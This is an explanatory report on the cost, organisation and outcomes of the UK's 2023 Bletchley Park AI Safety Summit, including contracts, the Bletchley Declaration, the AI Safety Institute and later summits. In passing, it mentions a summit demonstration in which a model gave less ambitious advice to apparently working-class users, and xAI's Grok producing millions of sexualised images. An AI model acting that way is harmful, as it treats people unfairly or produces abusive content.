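# The public cost of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

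## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and who organised it?

The AI Safety Summit was a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created as prime minister that February, organised it. The summit cost DSIT £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to the department's *Response* (2024) to a Freedom of Information request. Bletchley Park, now a museum, is a country estate in Milton Keynes, north-west of London, where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers worked on German ciphers during the Second World War.

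The summit was the first international meeting of governments on the safety of "frontier AI", the UK government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is best known for the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that 28 countries and the European Union agreed there.

### Why the government called it

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, on a trip to Washington for talks with President Biden. ChatGPT had been public for about six months. The week before, dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, and the UK government's press release that day, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the warning as part of the case for acting. The release also promotes the UK. It ranks the country third in the world in AI, credits leaving the EU with letting it move faster, and welcomes the American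 software company Palantir's decision to put its European AI headquarters there. So the government had at least two motives from the start, safety and national standing.

Matt Clifford gave the fuller argument five months later, when he appeared before MPs on 8 November. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-up founders, and was one of two people Sunak had appointed to lead the summit's negotiations, a job that ended two days after the hearing. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records his reasoning. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment tends to produce more capable models, but nobody, including their makers, can say beforehand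 exactly which capabilities will result, and by default the finished system is released to a very broad range of people. A government that wanted to discuss those models before they arrived therefore had to do so in 2023.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked what "safety" meant. Clifford said it depended on what powerful systems can do, who has access to them, and how far their actions match what the user intended. He also counted bias and election interference as safety risks. Clark then asked Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who gave evidence alongside Clifford, why, if bias was a safety matter, the United States was already drawing up detailed rules for its own agencies' use of AI while Britain was not. Mian did not accept that the UK was behind, and said the government preferred to rely on its existing regulators' powers.

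### Aims and timetable

The June announcement promised that countries, companies and researchers would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". The aims had become softer by 4 September, when the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for continuing international collaboration
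- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, such as ways of testing what models can do
- a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good

Most of these concern understanding and process, so almost any well-attended meeting was likely to make some progress on them. Clifford told the committee that, if asked in the summer, the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

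Only 21 weeks separated the summit's announcement from its opening day, and the government did not name the venue and dates until 24 August, less than ten weeks before the event. That release, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, also introduced the prime minister's representatives, Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant then on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Formal talks with other countries began in early September. An outline programme followed on 16 October. In the last week of October, the government published a discussion paper on frontier risks, Sunak gave a speech setting out the themes, and seven AI companies published their safety policies.

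The June, August and September announcements include no budget for the event. The hurry may well have raised the cost, since ten weeks leaves less time to compare suppliers than a year would, but that is an inference.

### Who came

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at "approximately 150 representatives". In early October, Clifford had expected about 100, citing the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

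The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page, dated 31 October, lists the confirmed organisations: 27 governments besides the UK's, seven multilateral bodies (including the United Nations and the European Commission), 40 entries from industry, and 46 from universities and civil society. With 120 outside organisations and roughly 150 people attending, most organisations can have sent only one person.

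Other counts differ slightly. The venue's announcement puts the number of countries at twenty-seven, presumably leaving out the host, and FCDO Services, an agency of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), counts nine international organisations where the official list has seven. None of these figures would include the police, contractors, journalists and officials looking after delegations, but the organisers had to check in and protect everyone on site.

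Some groups complained beforehand that the guest list favoured companies and researchers worried about distant catastrophes over those who study present-day harms. Mian told MPs that this division was "massively oversold". The list partly supports him, as it includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on harms that AI already causes. But attending did not necessarily give these groups influence over the agenda, and Clifford acknowledged that the summit focused in particular on catastrophic risk.

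### How the two days differed

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, opened the first day, and delegates then split up for eight roundtables. Researchers from the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which was becoming the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), opened the roundtables with demonstrations. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when the person asking seemed to be working class. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance of 16 October, four of the roundtables dealt with the risks of deliberate misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, loss of human control, and damage to society through things like bias and election disruption. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. The day closed with a panel on AI in education.

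On day two the summit split into two parallel tracks. Donelan chaired a session open to ministers from all 28 countries, while Sunak chaired a small group of governments. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) described plans for two sessions in Sunak's track. One, on priorities for the next five years, was for governments and international bodies, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The other included the companies. Clifford said the government had invited nine developers: the seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's firm, which Clifford called X and the official list gives as xAI.

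China took part in the first day and in Donelan's session, but not in Sunak's meeting with the companies about government testing of new models. Press reports had treated this as a possible falling-out. Clifford denied that, saying that the testing involved security co-operation among allies and that Chinese AI companies served customers only in China, where Western ones had none. The programme already included both tracks two weeks before the event, which partly supports his account, but it did not list which countries would join each track.

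### Who did what

DSIT organised the summit, and its civil servants handled the policy and the negotiations. Their work went well beyond the two days. Donelan's statement to Parliament on 9 November, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), refers to feedback from hundreds of UK stakeholders in the run-up, and the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK all hosted discussions.

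The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and the UK's embassies also worked on the summit, and the FCDO placed contracts for it. The FCDO's *AISS Accommodation* (2024) records £122,400 for Hotel MK to put up government staff and suppliers. A notice on the government's procurement site Contracts Finder (2024) records £21,000 to a company called Controlled Events for an exercise in which the agencies rehearsed together. The FCDO also had a standing contract worth up to £19.9 million with an event-production agency. It had signed this contract for the 2021 G7 summit and other major events, and a notice on Find a Tender, the government's site for bigger contracts, extends it to work in 2023. The £19.9 million is a ceiling that can cover several events, so it is not the price of any one of them.

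Because the FCDO was also involved, the £27.7 million that DSIT spent may not be the total cost to the public sector.

The Bletchley Park Trust, the independent charity that runs the museum, provided the venue. The wartime estate was not a conference centre, so the organisers had to build much of what they needed. FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit*, an account by a staff member who volunteered to look after the Australian delegation, mentions more than ten temporary structures in the grounds. The organisers also turned Milton Keynes's football stadium into an accreditation and security centre and set up an emergency services hub at the Milton Keynes Bowl, an outdoor concert venue. In preparation for the summit, the mansion received what Bletchley Park (2023) called "vital maintenance and conservation work".

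Thames Valley Police ran security. A report by the local radio station MKFM, *Police to provide constant presence as world leaders head to Milton Keynes*, describes fencing, barriers on roads and footpaths, and officers trained to spot people scouting a target, but gives no cost. Milton Keynes Council worked with the police and the Trust to limit disruption in the town.

### How spending like this becomes public

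Contract notices show single purchases. To get a total, somebody usually has to ask, and there are two main ways of asking.

Under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for recorded information. The body has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and, if it does, to release it, unless an exemption applies. For an international summit, the most likely exemptions are national security, commercial interests and personal data. A central government department can also refuse if finding the material would cost more than £600. A requester who thinks a refusal is wrong can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure.

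The Act legally requires public bodies to release information, but only what they already have on record. Officials do not have to explain a decision or produce a new analysis. DSIT's reply covers only DSIT, so a requester who wants the FCDO's or the police's spending has to ask each of them separately. Independent charities like the Bletchley Park Trust are outside the Act.

The wording of a request also matters a lot, and so does following up. In September 2024 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) about a conference on AI safety frameworks due to take place in San Francisco that November, including its budget and how DSIT had chosen the guests. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) gives the outcome as "Information partially disclosed". The requester wrote back the next day to point out that the selection criteria were missing, and DSIT's *Response* (2024)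 followed on 7 October.

Only MPs and members of the House of Lords can ask written questions. A minister replies in writing and Parliament publishes the answer. Members can ask for information that an FOI request cannot obtain, such as the reasons for a decision or what the government plans to do next. But no statute sets out what the answer must contain. Ministers must be open with Parliament and must not knowingly mislead it, but they can decline a question that would cost too much to answer, and a member who receives an inadequate reply has no commissioner to appeal to.

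The government gave little detail in its answers to several parliamentary questions about the summit. Before the event, a member asked how many officials were working on it, and the answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, named the departments involved. When asked in November 2023 for the invitation and attendance lists, Saqib Bhatti, a DSIT minister, pointed to the published list of organisations (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). When asked two months later for the names of the people who attended, he said that a more detailed list would appear "in due course" and that the department was following data protection procedures (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

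### Who answers for the summit now

Asking today is harder still because Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in July 2026. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and most digital work went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

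Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI as a whole and that three departments with wider briefs will find this harder. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that the division was still unclear in August, when the Commons science committee wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would end up.

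The government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention the 2023 summit. The Cabinet Office is the department most likely to have taken over responsibility for it, because it now has both AI policy and the institute launched at Bletchley. It is therefore the sensible place to start with a new FOI request, although one of the other two departments could hold DSIT's old financial records.

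## How much did the government spend, and on what?

The summit cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), the department's reply to a Freedom of Information request. The department received the request on 12 September 2024 and replied on 30 September. The substance of the reply, which is on the government's website, is a single sentence giving this figure.

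DSIT gave no breakdown, but the requester had not asked for one, and a more detailed request might have produced more information. The figure is the only known official total. A web search found no written answer from a minister about the cost, though Parliament's own records may contain one.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) the day before the request. The performance report at the front mentions the summit about half a dozen times but does not give its cost. The financial notes group spending by type, such as staff costs and operating expenditure, so they are unlikely to show the cost of one event. DSIT and its agencies spent £13.1 billion that year, nearly three quarters of it through the research funder UKRI.

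The summit did not make DSIT overspend, even though Sunak announced the event two months after the financial year had begun. According to its accounts, DSIT finished the year £53.0 million under its limit for day-to-day spending and £244.5 million under its limit for capital spending.

### What the figure may leave out

DSIT reported only its own spending, so the biggest uncertainty is which department paid for the event. The FCDO hired the events agency, the hotel and at least one consultant. If it later charged DSIT for them, £27.7 million could be close to the full cost of staging the summit. If each department paid for what it bought, the FCDO's spending would be on top of that figure and could run to many millions.

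The £27.7 million total probably includes most of the building work, because officials, briefings and preparatory meetings are unlikely to have cost that much by themselves. DSIT has not confirmed this.

DSIT's civil servants worked on the summit for about five months, and the department also did not say whether the total includes their salaries. It could reasonably have left them out, because it would have paid most of these people anyway. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the salary cost, because the government did not tell Parliament how many officials were involved.

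Some of the labour came from elsewhere, including volunteers from FCDO Services. DSIT also shared its back-office staff with the business and energy departments. One of DSIT's contract notices from that autumn lists a contact with an energy department email address.

The £27.7 million may not include VAT, the UK's sales tax, which is normally 20%. Government departments can reclaim VAT on some of the services they buy but not on others. If the figure excludes VAT and DSIT could reclaim none of it, the true cost would be higher by at most £5.5 million. This is an upper limit because it counts VAT on the whole sum, and salaries carry no VAT.

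The FOI figure covers spending "in the 23/24 financial year", so it may exclude some later bills, though probably fewer than that wording suggests. DSIT uses accruals accounting, which records a cost in the year the supplier does the work, regardless of when the invoice arrives. If the FOI figure follows the same rule, it would include work done in November 2023 and invoiced the following May, but not work done after March 2024.

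DSIT's reply does not mention the costs of Milton Keynes City Council or of policing, which could be the largest omission. Thames Valley Police had to protect guests including the American vice-president, the Italian prime minister and the UN secretary-general. A police force pays its officers' wages and overtime from its own budget unless somebody refunds it. In this case, DSIT or the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, could have done so.

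### What the contracts show

Public records allow a figure, or at least a rough guess, for five payments connected with the summit:

| Payment | Amount | Who paid | Part of the £27.7 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by the AI company Faculty | £487,325 | DSIT | Unknown, but it looks like a separate purchase |
| Hire of Bletchley Park | Perhaps £460,000 | "The organisers" | Probably |
| AI exhibition at Bletchley Park | £204,757 | UK government | Unknown |
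| Hotel rooms | £122,400 | FCDO | Unknown |
| Emergency rehearsal | £21,000 | FCDO | Unknown |

These five items come to about £1.3 million. Even if all of them belong in DSIT's total, they make up less than 5% of it, and the remaining £26 million or so has no public explanation.

Only two event contracts, for the hotel and the rehearsal, name the summit and have a published price. Together they equal about 0.5% of £27.7 million. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office booked Hotel MK from 20 October to 3 November, so some officials and suppliers were in Milton Keynes well before the delegates. The price is about £8,700 a night, enough for about 70 rooms at £120 each. The deadline on the notice is 15 August, nine days before the government announced the venue.

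According to Contracts Finder (2024), the FCDO chose the consultancy Controlled Events for the rehearsal on 10 October 2023, without a competition. The contract began on 17 October, only two weeks before the summit opened. The FCDO published both notices on 4 January 2024, two months after the summit ended.

The largest event contract was almost certainly the one with Identity, an East Sussex events agency that describes itself as the preferred agency of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) for major events. The FCDO (2023) valued its contract with Identity at £30 million in a notice published on 8 June 2023, the day after Sunak announced the summit. The £30 million is not the price of the summit, although it is close to £27.7 million.

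This is a call-off contract. The government agrees general terms with a group of suppliers in advance. A department then picks one of them, directly or after a short competition, and signs a contract that sets a maximum value but does not commit the department to spending it. The department orders each event separately through a "statement of work", and what it pays depends on those orders.

The contract also cannot have been written for the summit, because the FCDO signed it on 20 April 2023, seven weeks before the government announced the summit. It ran until 31 March 2025 and covered events in the UK, Europe and the rest of the world, but the notice does not name any of them.

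Identity's earlier £19.9 million contract with the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) gives an idea of how many events one contract's spending limit can cover. When the FCDO extended that contract in *Provision of Event Production Services* (2022), it expected to order up to £6 million of further work for a two-day conference on Ukraine's recovery and possibly a Commonwealth event and a summit with the Gulf states.

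That extension applied to work starting before 21 March 2023, and nobody had announced an AI summit by then. So the FCDO presumably ordered the summit under the £30 million contract, though neither it nor Identity has confirmed this. The summit's statement of work, which would give the actual price, has not come to light.

Web searches turn up no further contract notices for large parts of the event, including transport, security and catering. One likely reason is subcontracting, which the FCDO expected under Identity's earlier agreement. If Identity hired the caterers and marquee firms itself, the government would have had no separate contracts to publish.

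*FCDO Transport Advisory Service for Major Events 2023* (2024) is a £3.2 million Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office contract for moving heads of government, delegates and journalists around at major events. Although its title gives the period as 2023 to 2025, the FCDO concluded it on 14 April 2024, more than five months after the summit, so it is not relevant here. Somebody else must have planned the transport for Bletchley.

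It is less clear whether Faculty's contract counts as summit spending. DSIT bought "AI Safety Research Services" from the company for £487,325, and the notice on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the summit's web page. The work ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, on the grounds that Faculty had "a unique capability". The price in Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* excludes VAT, which would bring it to about £585,000.

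However, the full title in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) ends with "Taskforce Faculty", which suggests that the department bought the research for the Frontier AI Taskforce. Faculty's work may have gone into the taskforce's demonstrations at the summit, but a government that wanted to test AI models would have needed such research even without a summit. Nothing ties the contract to the £27.7 million, so it is safer to treat it as a separate purchase.

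### Building a venue in six weeks

Identity's list of services helps explain why a meeting of about 150 representatives cost so much. The agency handled branding, delegate management, production and digital content, including a live-stream website that drew more than 15,200 users. It also had to build much of the venue. Identity says it had six weeks' notice, so it would have started work around 20 September.

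In that time, the contractor put up four large temporary structures and converted the existing buildings for very senior guests. FCDO Services counts more than ten temporary structures, presumably because it includes smaller ones or those of other contractors. Workers were still fitting out the interior when FCDO Services volunteers walked round the site before the summit.

Most of the expense of a temporary venue is the same whether delegates stay for two days or two weeks, because a crew has to bring in the structures, connect power and heating, and take everything away. The summit also needed staff and equipment at the football stadium and the Milton Keynes Bowl. A purpose-built conference centre would have needed less of this, but would have lacked Bletchley Park's link to Turing and the codebreakers.

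### What the museum received

The Bletchley Park Trust closed the site to visitors for nine days. Its *Annual Report & Accounts 2023* says the organisers paid a hire fee, which made up for the lost income, and also funded "certain repair and refreshment works". It does not disclose either amount.

The accounts contain a clue to the fee. The Trust's income from "property rentals and charges" rose from £109,488 in 2022 to £574,812 in 2023, the year of the summit. The Bletchley Park Trust's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* lists £111,362 for 2024. Income in 2023 was therefore about £464,000 higher than in the year before or after. Rent from leases does not explain the increase, since it was £75,000 in 2023 and almost the same in 2024.

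This is still only a clue, because the Trust does not link that line of its accounts to the summit. The "charges" could include other things, such as electricity or staff time that it billed to the organisers, and part of the fee could be under another heading.

The museum's normal takings also suggest some caution about treating the whole £464,000 as the hire fee. In 2023 the Trust earned about £13,000 per open day from visitors, the shop and catering, so nine days of closure would have cost it roughly £120,000. A £464,000 fee would be almost four times that. This is possible for an exclusive booking at short notice, and the fee would still be less than 2% of DSIT's total.

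The value of the repairs is even less certain. During 2023 the Trust had the stonework on the front of the mansion cleaned and repaired, redecorated some of the interior, resurfaced some roads and demolished an unsafe prefabricated building. It does not specify which of these jobs the organisers paid for, but the museum kept the benefit of that work after the summit.

Elsewhere in the 2023 accounts, the Bletchley Park Trust calls DSIT "the organisers of the AI Safety Summit". So DSIT probably paid for both the hire and the repairs, either directly or through Identity, and both costs are probably included in the £27.7 million.

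DSIT also agreed to fund an exhibition, *The Age of AI*, to mark the summit. The Bletchley Park Trust received £204,757 for it in 2024 and spent most of that year's exhibition money on lasting assets. The exhibition covers AI's effects on people's lives today and its historical links to the wartime codebreakers. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, opened it at Bletchley Park on 6 February 2025, and the museum planned to keep it open for two years.

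The exhibition fund already held £23,898 at the start of 2024, but most of that cannot have come from the summit. According to the Trust's figures, at most £6,006 of it could have been new money in 2023, so the Trust must have held at least £17,892 of it before Sunak announced the event.

DSIT's total may or may not include the £204,757, depending partly on when the department counted it. The FOI figure stops at 31 March 2024, while the Trust reports by calendar year and does not give the payment date. Even if the money fell within DSIT's 2023–24 accounts, the department may have treated the exhibition funding as a museum grant and left it out of the summit's cost.

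## What did the summit produce?

The summit produced two international statements, a scientific report and a series of further summits. The government also used it to launch the AI Safety Institute. None of this was legally binding. A week later, Labour's Matt Rodda told the Commons that all the commitments were voluntary, and asked what would happen if a company stopped co-operating. Michelle Donelan replied that a law would have taken about a year and that the next models were due within six months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

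### The Bletchley Declaration

In the declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cyber security and biotechnology. Both the United States and China agreed to the text, which was probably the main diplomatic success of the two days. Donelan told MPs that sceptics had first expected China to stay away, and then to refuse to sign. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

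The countries promised very little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, accepting that these would differ. On frontier AI, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. The declaration contains no deadlines for policy, no money, no limits on what companies may build and no procedure for checking whether a country has done anything. AI companies were not parties to it, and the countries only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to handle dangerous capabilities.

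In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries welcomed "the recognition that" the protection of human rights, fairness, privacy and several other matters need to be addressed. Donelan made the text sound firmer when she told MPs that the countries had agreed on these things.

The declaration would not have existed without the summit, but the summit's effect on national laws is hard to find. The two biggest sets of AI rules of the time were already in progress. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. Greg Clark mentioned both in the same debate and worried that other countries would set the rules before Britain did.

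### The agreement on testing

Sunak's smaller meeting on the second day ended with a statement about testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten participating countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The EU also took part, but China did not. The nine participating developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

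The participants accepted that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Developers would remain responsible for testing their own models. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also test models developed in their countries. They planned to build their own expertise and to share results where it was safe. But the statement does not give governments the right to see a model or the power to delay its release.

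Donelan told MPs that the UK had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment". In a written statement to Parliament, she added that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models. The chair's statement contains no such promise. The companies may have made that promise at the summit, but the published agreement is weaker than ministers suggested.

After the summit, the UK institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results in late 2024. By the time of its last annual report, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT (2026). This is progress since 2023, but the count does not show how many of the tests came before release or whether any of them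 led a developer to change a model.

The summit was only partly responsible for this access. Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models. In July, seven companies promised the White House they would allow outside testing before release. The summit brought in more governments and companies, and the UK offered an institute to do the testing.

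The British system still relies on consent. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review this approach. She said the institute's checks had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images.

In 2026 the US government went further and asked for time to assess what GPT-5.6 could do, so OpenAI first released the model only to "trusted partners". *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this to an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. Both cases fit the idea, accepted at Bletchley, that governments should examine powerful models developed in their own countries, but national security concerns are enough to explain them without the summit.

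### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit. It was mainly a new name for the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The government had announced the taskforce, with its own £100 million, in April 2023, before it announced the summit. The summit's £27.7 million therefore did not pay for the institute.

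The UK AI Safety Institute's first task was to have tests ready for the AI models expected in 2024. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it began with two partners, the new US AI Safety Institute and Singapore. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that the government had confirmed the institute's funding for the rest of the decade.

The government might well have made the taskforce permanent without a summit, but the summit added a deadline and an audience. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed the institute on the day of its launch, which may have made it harder for them to refuse access later.

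The institute's remit has since narrowed. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour minister then in charge of DSIT, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle explained in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that it would work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He presented these as the priorities the team had always had, which is not quite right, because the launch announcement had included "social harms like bias and misinformation" and the taskforce had demonstrated a case of class bias at the summit.

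AISI has outlasted the government that created it and the department that ran it. It received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury's plan for departmental budgets, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT includes this money in a research budget that runs for four years from April 2026, so the £240 million would average £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute now has more than 100 technical staff.

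### The scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. A panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise him.

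The publication, now called the International AI Safety Report, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. It does not recommend particular policies. The interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international summit.

AISI provides the secretariat. For the 2025–26 edition, the department agreed to pay £720,000 to Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Mila would hire the writers, designers and proofreaders. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the department awarded the contract without competition because the writers needed to answer to Bengio. The work began in May 2025, so this money is also outside the £27.7 million.

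The report is the easiest of the Bletchley agreements to trace to the summit. Sunak proposed it in his speech the week before, the countries endorsed it, and it has appeared regularly since. Governments do not have to act on its findings, but at least one has used them. When Kyle renamed AISI, he cited the 2025 edition's warning that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

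The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN report has a wider scope, including the economy, human rights and child safety. It was not an outcome of Bletchley. The overlap may make it harder to justify funding both.

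### Spending announced at the same time

Ministers announced a lot of money around the summit, most of it for projects that did not depend on the meeting. The biggest item was £300 million, of which £200 million was new, for the AI Research Resource, a network connecting new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge for researchers to use. techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) notes that the government had promised the other £100 million in March 2023, three months before it announced the summit.

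The summit may have influenced the size or timing of that increase, particularly as the government gave AISI priority access to the computers. But Britain had a reason to buy them even without the summit. Rodda told MPs that the government had less computing power than Finland or Italy earlier in the year. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, launched in July 2025.

Donelan's written statement also lists £118 million for AI skills, £100 million for AI in the life sciences, and a £32 million philanthropic partnership for UK Biobank, a large health research database. The government could have announced these British schemes without a summit. The £80 million programme for AI in Africa is more plausibly a result of the summit, because its partners included Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, and international meetings help bring such partners together. But they could have agreed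 it elsewhere, and not all of the £80 million was British money.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration ended with a promise to meet again in 2024. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full one after a year.

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more specific promises from companies than Bletchley had. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would test its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These commitments were voluntary too, and each company could set its own limit.

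This built on work done for the Bletchley summit. Seven companies published safety policies just before it, in response to a UK document on good practice. Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, so the idea was not entirely the government's. But the UK turned one developer's practice into something governments expected of the whole industry, and the organisers in Seoul then persuaded more than twice as many companies to sign up.

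France called the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and public benefit than the earlier summits had. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed the summit's main statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK did not. The British government thought the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That same month Kyle took "safety" out of the institute's name, and the American government did the same with its own institute in June.

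India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused strongly on economic development and wider access to AI. The UK had started a series of summits at Bletchley that other countries wanted to host, but it could not set the agendas for later ones.

### The Manchester Compact

AI safety became central to British policy again in late 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the new prime minister wanted to broker an international agreement on AI. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027.

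On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
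- AI serves purposes like science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham's urgency came partly from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent the day before. The institute wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". It warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

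The summit is connected to the compact mainly through this institute, which will also publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The announcement does not mention Bletchley, and the advances of 2026 might have led any British government to do something similar.

The compact is still only a proposal, but it would go further than the Bletchley Declaration if countries agreed to incident reporting and independent checks. The G20 leaders are not due to meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. Of the G20's 19 member countries, all but Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies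 among the obstacles.

The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a UK AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the November 2023 debate, Labour called for binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. Labour has been in government since July 2024, but AISI still needs those companies' permission to test their models before release.

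## Was the summit good value for money?

Hardly anyone has judged the summit knowing what it cost. Most published verdicts date from November 2023, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not disclose the £27.7 million cost until ten months later. The early commentators judged the guest list, the agreements and the prime minister. No MP asked about the cost when Michelle Donelan reported to the Commons a week after the summit, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

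A web search found no MP, newspaper or campaigner against public waste who has since criticised the £27.7 million. That may only be because few people noticed the figure, which DSIT published in a one-sentence FOI reply. Labour was in government by then, and the Conservatives, who as the opposition would normally criticise a department's spending, had held the summit themselves.

### Criticisms and replies

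John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the value of the Bletchley Declaration might be "largely symbolic". In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he complained that the declaration stretched "safety" to cover everything from catastrophe to the UN's development goals, and that somebody still had to turn this list into regulation. But he considered China's participation vital.

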